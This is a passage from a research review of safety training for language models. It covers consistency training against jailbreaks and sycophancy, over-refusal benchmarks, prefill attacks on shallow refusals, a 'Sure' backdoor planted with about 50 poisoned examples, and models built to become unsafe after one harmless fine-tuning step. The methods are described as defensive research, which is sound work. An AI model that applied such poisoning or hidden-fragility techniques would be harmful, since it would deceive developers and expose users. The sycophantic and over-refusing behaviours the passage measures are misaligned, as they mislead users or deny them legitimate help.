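The retest used a much smaller training set. The researchers put each of 400 harmful requests into four jailbreaks and kept the requests that the model refused without a jailbreak but answered with at least one of the four. This left between 65 and 175 requests. The retest also used LoRA at a low rank. The training was probably too weak, since answer-matching on opinionated questions hardly reduced one common measure of sycophancy either. Repeating the Gemini result may take more data or stronger training, and the retest doesn't show which.

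They had more success with a new method that matches where each token attends. It roughly halved the ClearHarm rate in both Gemma 3 models, but raised it from 6% to 27% in Qwen3-4B, which had been the safest of the five models. After this training, all five had rates between 23% and 31%. Consistency training can therefore make a model less safe if it already resists most jailbreaks.

### Fresh answers and old ones

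Consistency training requires fresh answers from the current model, and generating them takes more compute than reusing saved ones. To see whether the extra compute is worthwhile, Irpan and colleagues also trained models on answers from older models.

For sycophancy, fresh answers were clearly better. Training Gemini on the old answers, which came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowered its MMLU score from 90% to 66% and made it accept users' wrong suggestions more often than before training. Training it on its own answers made it slightly better at resisting suggestions than before, and lowered its MMLU score by only about one point.

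For jailbreaks, the old answers came from the previous generation of the same model family, and the results were mixed.

| Model | Source of refusals | ClearHarm: attack success | WildJailbreak lookalikes answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Itself | 33.7% | 92.4% | 65.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 2 | 3.9% | 81.9% | 64.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Itself | 11.0% | 89.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 2 | 6.1% | 69.9% | 81.1% |
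| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Itself | 2.9% | 73.1% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.2% | 87.5% | 84.9% |

In each pair, the version that resisted more attacks also refused more harmless lookalikes. The source of the answers may have affected how cautious the model became more than how well it told harmful requests from harmless ones. MMLU scores were slightly lower with the old answers in every pair, but training on Gemini's own answers also lowered its score from the original 90.3%.

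Irpan and colleagues suggest that the older Gemini and Gemma models weren't outdated enough to do much damage, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo was far behind Gemini 2.5 Flash. They add that the main jailbreak tests measured over-refusal, which may not reveal a loss of ability. The type of answer probably matters too. The sycophancy answers worked through questions, so training on them could make a model reason worse, while training on short refusals could hardly do so.

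So fresh refusals are useful mainly when the developer's guidelines have changed. If they haven't, answers from a recent model seem to work about as well.

### Correcting the model's own answers

Answer-matching has a limitation that fresh data doesn't remove. The model learns from finished refusals, but never from what it would itself write in reply to the jailbreak. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, change this. ("On-policy" means that the training uses text from the model's current version.)

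Their method starts with two copies of the model. The teacher stays frozen and sees the bare request, while the student sees the jailbreak. At each training step, the student writes an answer to the jailbreak. The teacher writes nothing, but calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token of that answer. The student then trains to reduce

δ = log p_S(token | j(x), answer so far) − log p_T(token | x, answer so far)

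averaged over its own answers, where p_S and p_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two.

Suppose an answer can begin only with "Sure" or "Sorry". Given the jailbreak, the student assigns "Sure" a probability of 0.9. Given the bare request, the teacher assigns it 0.01. If the student writes "Sure", δ is log(0.9/0.01), or about 4.5, so training makes that opening less likely. If it writes "Sorry", δ is log(0.1/0.99), or about −2.3, so training makes that opening more likely.

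Wang and colleagues' backdoor repair also trains a student to match a frozen teacher's probabilities, but does so while the answer is still blank. Here the student is trained to match the teacher at every token of the answer, including those that follow a mistake. The teacher's probabilities may be a poor guide after a mistake, because its input is then a harmful request followed by the start of a compliant answer, as in a prefill attack. The most useful corrections probably come in the first few tokens.

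Han and colleagues trained three open models on 100 HarmBench requests. Each request had one jailbreak, usually a role-play or invented scenario that another language model had written. They tested the models on 100 other requests with jailbreaks of the same kind.

They also built an adaptive attacker for each trained model. They used reinforcement learning to teach a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model which jailbreaks worked on its target. Each attacker trained on 15 of the test requests and then attacked 83 others, with up to 40 attempts at each.

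The table gives attack success rates and scores on tests of science (GPQA), mathematics (MATH-500) and instruction following (IFEval), all as percentages.

| Model | Training | Fixed jailbreaks | Adaptive attacks | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 32 | 95 | 41 | 89 | 84 |
| Qwen3-4B | Answer-matching | 0 | 17 | 39 | 88 | 45 |
| Qwen3-4B | On-policy | 0 | 0 | 43 | 89 | 68 |
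| Qwen3-8B | None | 38 | 100 | 57 | 81 | 84 |
| Qwen3-8B | Answer-matching | 4 | 12 | 17 | 57 | 77 |
| Qwen3-8B | On-policy | 0 | 1 | 38 | 59 | 76 |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 36 | 94 | 63 | 91 | 74 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Answer-matching | 0 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | On-policy | 1 | 0 | 58 | 88 | 62 |

(The paper's abstract and main text give other figures for adaptive attacks after answer-matching. These come from its table of results.)

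The two methods did about equally well on the fixed jailbreaks. The adaptive attacker found weaknesses in both answer-matched Qwen models but almost none in the on-policy ones. The answer-matched gpt-oss-20b's perfect score is weak evidence of resistance to jailbreaks, because that model had lost most of its general ability.

The on-policy method's effect on ability was more than "minimal". Qwen3-8B lost 19 points on GPQA and 22 on MATH-500, and the other two models lost 12 to 16 on instruction following. The jailbreak experiments didn't include harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, so a model that had learned to refuse any role-play would also have scored well on safety.

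The comparison may also be unfair to answer-matching. Han and colleagues trained with it for five to nine passes over 100 examples, at ten times the learning rate used for on-policy training. Irpan and colleagues made one pass over about ten times as many examples and chose the learning rate by testing. The damage to gpt-oss-20b looks more like a result of overtraining than an unavoidable result of learning from finished answers.

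The comparison on sycophancy is fairer, since both methods made one pass over about 12,000 to 14,000 prompts. Averaged over three models, the rate of choosing the user's wrong answer fell from 15.4% to 11.2% with answer-matching and to 8.1% with the on-policy method. In one example, the answer-matched Qwen3-8B mentioned a study that pointed to the right answer, then chose the wrong one because the prompt attributed it to "a leading expert", while the on-policy version chose the answer the study supported.

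The on-policy method is much slower because the student has to write new answers throughout training. It took about 16 hours in total to train the three models against jailbreaks, compared with 0.3 hours for answer-matching. It is also unclear how well the defence holds against other kinds of attack, because the adaptive attacker was a small model that started from examples of the role-play jailbreaks used in training.

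### When the answer to the bare request is bad

All these methods rely on the model behaving well when the added text is absent. Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when it doesn't, in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They fine-tuned open models to misbehave in one of four ways and then applied consistency training. The table gives the average change in the rate of misbehaviour, in percentage points, over 20 runs each.

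| Misbehaviour | Answer-matching | Activation-matching |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on how a task is scored | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Broad misbehaviour learned from narrow harmful data | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Relying on misleading cues in reviews | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Consistency training made the sycophantic models more sycophantic. Africa and Mani explain that these models were already sycophantic on all kinds of prompts, so their answers to clean prompts often contained the sycophancy that the training was meant to remove. The increase was reliable for activation-matching, which reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs. Answer-matching reduced it in 7 of 20, so the increase under that method could be due to chance.

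The drop in the first two kinds of misbehaviour is harder to explain. Africa and Mani suggest that cheating takes many forms and breaks down easily, while agreeing with the user is a single stable habit that consistency reinforces. A simpler explanation for part of the result may be that they taught the misbehaviour with LoRA, and backdoors planted that way are comparatively easy to remove with further training. In a control experiment, simply training the models on their own answers also reduced cheating by 7 points.

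None of the four faults was a willingness to fulfil harmful requests, so this is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. It still gives some cause for concern, because the misbehaving models' average score on StrongREJECT, a 0-to-1 measure of compliance with harmful requests, rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training. The score rose in 489 of 494 runs, though any further fine-tuning might have had a similar effect.

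Irpan and colleagues' filter keeps harmful answers out of the targets for jailbreak training, but it also leaves the model's worst gaps unfixed, because it removes the harmful requests that the model answers even without a jailbreak. The developer has to fix those gaps first, with refusals from another source.

Training on good answers to clean prompts isn't always enough either. Gemma models can produce distressed-sounding replies when a user repeatedly rejects their answers. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B to reply as calmly as it does without the rejections. Its replies became calmer, but the success rate of ClearHarm jailbreaks rose from 49% to 87%. The model had apparently learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request.

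A model with a serious fault can still supply good answers if the fault depends on the prompt. Gautam and colleagues showed this with inoculation prompting, in which a developer who has to train on harmful data adds an instruction describing the bad behaviour to every example. The model learns to associate the behaviour with the instruction and mostly behaves well without it. But the instruction then works like a backdoor trigger. When the researchers added it back, three models trained on reckless sports advice gave misaligned answers 29% to 40% of the time.

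Gautam and colleagues collected 200 answers that each model gave without the instruction, and trained it to give the same answers with the instruction present. Wang and colleagues used the same repair on backdoors. Here the trigger is the instruction, which the developer created and therefore knows. After the repair, the misaligned answers almost disappeared, even when the researchers reworded the instruction. Training on 200 ordinary Alpaca examples instead helped only partly. Gautam and colleagues tested the models straight after the repair, so the link between the instruction and the misaligned answers may have been suppressed rather than removed.

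If the model answers the bare request badly, a developer can also give the teacher a better prompt. Han and colleagues did this with safety warnings that a model omits even though it has the relevant knowledge. In one case, a parent asks for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old. The teacher's prompt includes the fact that children under two shouldn't eat them uncut, and the student is trained to warn the parent without seeing that fact in its prompt. The on-policy method beat supervised fine-tuning on two of three models and matched it on the third, in areas of safety that the training data didn't cover. However, the method can't teach good behavior that no prompt can elicit from the teacher.

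## What models learn about when to refuse

A model that refuses every jailbreak in its training data could have learned any of four things. It may recognise that the request is harmful. It may ignore the jailbreak text around the request and respond as if that text weren't there. It may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even if the request is harmless. Or it may have learned only to open with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that".

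More jailbreaks of the same kind can't tell these apart, because all four lead to a refusal. Three other tests can.

| What the model learned | Harmless request, familiar wrapping | Harmful request, new wrapping | Harmful request, with a compliant opening already written |
|---|---|---|---|
| To recognise harm | Answers | Refuses | Should break off and refuse |
| To ignore familiar wrappings | Answers | May comply | Unclear |
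| To refuse anything that looks wrapped | Refuses | Complies if the wrapping looks ordinary | Unclear |
| To open with a stock phrase | Depends on what prompts the phrase | Depends on what prompts the phrase | Complies |

Testing a model on a harmful request that it used to answer even when asked plainly can help show whether training taught it to recognise harm or only to ignore the wrapping around a request. If it learned only to ignore the wrapping, it will still answer that request, wrapped or not.

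Real models probably learn to refuse based on a mixture of the harmful request and the jailbreak wording around it. The Llama 2 models trained on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts without its harmless lookalikes had evidently learned to refuse the wording, and Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted somewhat toward doing the same after answer-matching.

### How XSTest and OR-Bench measure over-refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a widely used test of whether a model refuses harmless questions because of the words in them. It has 250 handwritten safe questions, 25 of each of ten types. Some contain a word with a second, harmful meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"). Others put violence in a harmless setting, such as building a weapon in Minecraft, or ask about history or the private details of fictional characters. Another 200 questions are safe questions made unsafe with as few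 changes as possible, such as asking how to kill a person instead of a Python process. The test includes these because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the safe questions alone.

The researchers read all the answers and counted partial refusals separately. For instance, a model might call killing time at an airport unsafe and then suggest ways to pass the time. Llama 2's largest chat model fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%. Without Meta's original system prompt, the figures were 14% and 16%, so the prompt doubled the total refusal rate. GPT-4 fully refused only 16 questions, 13 of them about fictional characters' private details. These results are from 2023, but Röttger and colleagues' explanation, that models react too strongly to particular words, has held up well.

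*OR-Bench* (2024) automates the writing of such prompts. Its definition of over-refusal includes borderline cases, such as a shopkeeper asking about common shoplifting methods. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses the test and reports that it contains 80,000 prompts, with a smaller set that is hard even for strong models.

Over-refusal tests mostly use single messages, as *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) points out, so they don't measure whether a model over-refuses later in a conversation. XSTest's questions also have no jailbreak text around them, so a model that refuses all questions wrapped in such text, even harmless ones, could still score well on it.

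### Harmless details in harmful prompts

Most of the words in a harmful prompt are harmless. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video includes the phrase "Can you help me" and the idea of making a video. Training a model to refuse this request can make it more likely to refuse other requests with those parts. Xue and colleagues call such parts "refusal triggers". Unlike backdoor triggers, they are not planted deliberately.

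To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harm from each harmful training prompt and keep everything else. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. They then trained a version of Llama 3 8B without safety training to refuse the original prompts. The model refused 4% of the harmless rewrites before this training and all of them after training on refusals alone. When the training data also included harmless examples, it refused 71% of the close rewrites but only 45% of looser ones that left out several details. The more a harmless prompt resembled something in the training data, the more likely the model was to refuse it.

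As a remedy, Xue and colleagues paired 248 of these harmless prompts with helpful answers and used the pairs in place of about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca.

| Llama 3 8B without safety training | Before refusal training | After, with 22,000 Alpaca examples | After, with 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| School mathematics problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
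| Harmful SORRY-Bench requests not refused | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The matched examples worked far better and made the model only slightly less safe, although it still refused hard OR-Bench prompts much more often than before. The benefit may be unusually large. No developer would release a model that refuses 96% of school mathematics problems, so the refusal training was probably too strong to begin with. In Qwen2.5, the refusal rate on the same problems fell by less, from 30% to zero.

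Lu and colleagues found that refusals of harmful prompts and of harmless lookalikes rose together during training. By their measure, the model treated the two kinds of prompt very similarly throughout, so ordinary fine-tuning had done little to separate them. They therefore added a stage before the safety training that uses 500 harmful prompts and XSTest's 250 safe ones to push the vectors for the two kinds apart at a middle layer. For comparison, they tried simply adding the 250 safe prompts, with answers, to the safety training data.

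| Share of OR-Bench prompts answered | Safety training alone | Safe prompts added | Vectors separated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 69% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% | 59% | 85% |

In the two larger models, separating the vectors lowered the share of safe responses to harmful prompts by no more than two percentage points. It also reduced quality somewhat. Llama's score on one science test fell from 45% to 39%, and a judge model chose its answers in only 46% of comparisons with the model that had safety training alone.

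Adding lookalikes helped much less here than in Xue and colleagues' experiment. XSTest's questions had no particular connection to the harmful prompts in Lu and colleagues' data and were mixed with 20,000 ordinary examples. Xue and colleagues made each lookalike from a harmful prompt in the same data set and used no other harmless examples. Lookalikes probably work best when they share details with the prompts the model is learning to refuse, but nobody has directly compared the two kinds.

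### The stock phrase and the reason

The wording of refusals also affects over-refusal. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each refusal into a stock statement and the reason that follows. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 harmful prompts, varying only the form of the refusals. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with a judge model counting partial and overcautious answers as refusals.

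| Refusals in the training data | Safe XSTest questions answered | Harmful AdvBench requests answered | Harmful MaliciousInstruct requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then reason | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Statement only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason, with the statement at the end | 60% | 2% | 4% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason that names the request | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Dropping the statement and keeping only the reasons nearly doubled the share of safe questions that the model answered. It made the model slightly less safe on one test of plain harmful requests, but not on jailbreak-style prompts, where the average rate of harmful answers was 20% with only the reasons and 21% with both the statement and the reasons.

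When Kim and Kim replaced the apology with "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, the model still answered only 44% of the safe questions, so the apology itself was not the main problem. Rotating 15 different refusal statements raised the figure to 55%. The model seems to learn to produce a fixed opening in response to suspicious words, before it has identified what the user wants. To give a reason such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal", it has to identify the request first.

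In another experiment, the refusal statement appeared only in answers to prompts containing one chosen word. With "shoot", the share of harmless questions about shooting that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, while the shares for drugs and stealing didn't change. The evidence for the other words is weaker, because the share of questions about money that the model answered fell from 60% to 42% or less whichever word was chosen, and there were only 50 questions per word.

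This is another drawback of the fixed lists of refusals that developers sometimes use as clean answers. But tests that search for the phrases in those lists could count a refusal that gives only a reason as a successful attack.

### Refusals that are only a few words deep

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers 69% of the time. Starting its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered that rate to 2%, so a model can look safe after learning little more than to begin its answers with a refusal.

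They also ran the chat model and the base model on the same harmful answers and compared the two models' probabilities at each token. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) · p(rest of h | x, h₁)

If training makes the first token h₁ very unlikely, the whole answer becomes unlikely, even if the second factor doesn't change. A prefill attack supplies the start of the answer, which bypasses the first factor. Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully 42% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57% of the time when given the first 40.

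Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse after it has started a harmful answer. People don't write training examples that start to explain a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never starts a harmful answer, so it gets little practice at stopping partway through one.

Qi and colleagues therefore built recovery examples. Each contains a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and an abrupt refusal. In half the cases k is zero, and in the rest it is a random number up to 100. The loss covers only the refusal, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful beginning. Recovery examples resemble clean-answer pairs, but the text the model has to overcome is in the answer instead of the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned the chat model on 256 recovery examples, along with Alpaca prompts and the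 model's own original answers.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automatically generated suffix (AdvBench) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Unusual sampling settings (the same 330 instructions) | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The improvement carried over to attacks that don't supply any of the answer, though less completely. On ordinary instructions, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

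Xue and colleagues tested a similar kind of training for over-refusal, with less reassuring results. Teaching a model to refuse late in an answer doesn't show it which requests to refuse. Llama 2's refusal rate on hard OR-Bench prompts rose from 5% to 99.9% when they used Alpaca as the harmless data, and to 55% when they used their matched prompts.

Like recovery examples, staged preference training can make refusals deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares it with standard preference training. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens of a harmful answer. It also made the models more resistant to attacks that supply the opening of the answer.

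A model may still recognise harm long after it has stopped acting on that recognition. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted answers by inserting the markers that normally open the assistant's turn, then read the model's internal vectors at those markers. The later in the answer the markers were inserted, the more clearly the vectors separated harmful answers from harmless ones. The vector at the last word of the answer gave a much weaker signal. So at least some failures happen because the model recognises harm but doesn't refuse, and training on more examples of harmful requests might not fix that.

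### How little text it takes to switch refusals off

The opening of an answer can also switch a model from refusing to complying. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) planted a backdoor in Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. In the poisoned examples, the answer to a harmful prompt with a trigger was the single word "Sure". Similar prompts without the trigger had refusals as answers, and the rest of the data was harmless, so the training data contained no harmful answers.

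About 50 poisoned examples were enough to implant the backdoor, whether the full training set had 1,000 examples or 10,000. With the trigger present, the models almost always began with "Sure", and they gave a harmful answer 60% to 80% of the time. This would be expected if refusal depends mainly on how a response begins, because the models could already continue from an agreeable opening. The effect was much weaker when all the training prompts were harmless. The smaller Llama then gave harmful answers to about 20% of requests with the trigger and 5% without it.

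GPT-3.5 Turbo also learned to write "Sure", but stopped there. Tan and colleagues attribute this to its stronger safety training. The model may instead have copied the training answers more exactly, since they also ended after one word. Such a reply is neither a refusal nor harmful, which is a good reason to label refusal and harm separately, as *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) does.

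The study covers only three models, but "Sure" would pass any filter that looks for harmful answers. Tan and colleagues suggest checking prompts and answers together, for example by searching for many different prompts with the same one-word answer.

### Whether learned refusals last

Further training can quickly remove a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and after six training steps its rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 88%. Harmless data can have a similar but weaker effect, and training the model to summarise conversations raised the rate to 23%.

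Fine-tuning on the harmful examples changed the probabilities of the first few tokens most, so the researchers tried a loss that keeps the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values. With this loss, the rate of harmful answers was 4.6% instead of 89% after fine-tuning on the harmful examples. After fine-tuning on the summaries it was 3%, and summarising skill barely fell. The loss also cut the success rate of a backdoor in the fine-tuning data from 91% to 11%. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could use this loss, but it offers no protection once the weights are public, because an attacker can fine-tune with a different loss.

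Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that testing a model's outputs can't guarantee that its refusals will last through further training. Two models with different weights can give exactly the same outputs, and the same training step can then change them in different ways.

For example, a model with two weights might have the output f(x) = w₂w₁x. Weights of 1 and 1 give the same outputs as weights of 10 and 0.1, since both products are 1. But a small training step changes the product in proportion to w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second, so the same step changes the second model's output about 50 times as much.

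A wide layer allows much finer control. Bakman and colleagues replace two weight matrices W₂W₁ with

(W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)

The matrix A cancels out, so it doesn't change any output, but it does change the gradients. One theorem shows that for almost any update data and any forbidden answer, someone could choose A so that a single training step makes the model give that answer. No number of questions asked before the update would reveal this. A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden answers one can hide this way grows in proportion to the width of the layer.

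The proof shows that such weights can exist, but not that ordinary training would ever produce them. It uses a simplified network that ends in two linear layers, and the update changes only those layers. The right A depends on the update data, so the theorem doesn't describe one model that fails after every possible update.

To show that real language models can behave this way, Bakman and colleagues built some. They collected 1,000 prompts with safe answers from the model itself. For 1,000 unsafe answers, they used its base version, which they prompted with handwritten unsafe examples. A safety classifier filtered both sets. They then trained the model to minimise

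L(θ; safe) + L(θ − η∇L(θ; harmless); unsafe)

where θ is the model's weights and η is the step size. The first term makes the model answer safely now. The second makes it answer unsafely after one training step on 32 harmless Alpaca examples. Here clean answers help to hide a fault instead of repairing one.

The table shows the share of safe answers to AdvBench's harmful requests before and after one training step on different harmless datasets. Dolly is another general instruction dataset.

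| Model | Before | Same 32 Alpaca examples | Other Alpaca examples | Dolly | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama-3.2-3B | 98% | 97% | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Constructed Llama-3.2-3B | 95% | 9% | 9% | 22% | 92% |
| Ordinary Mistral-7B | 85% | 81% | 85% | 79% | 79% |
| Constructed Mistral-7B | 95% | 4% | 23% | 8% | 85% |

The constructed models looked as safe as the ordinary ones until the update. The Llama model was still safe only 19% of the time after 200 steps on the same Alpaca examples. The drops were smaller on two other safety tests. The method failed with a step size ten times smaller, because the model was already unsafe before the update. Bakman and colleagues also built models that began to give false answers or reveal private information after one step.

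The ordinary models changed little, so these experiments give no evidence that such extreme fragility arises by itself, and Bakman and colleagues don't claim that it does. They didn't use the method in the proof to build their fragile models. Those models' outputs differ somewhat from those of ordinary models, so a thorough enough test might in principle catch them before an update. Bakman and colleagues reply that an attacker could add the questions from any known test to the safe training data.

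Training a copy of each constructed model on harmless data and testing it again would have exposed both, but only with the right data. After one training step on school mathematics, the constructed Llama still answered safely 92% of the time. A developer can't test every update a future user might make, just as a defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't test every possible trigger.
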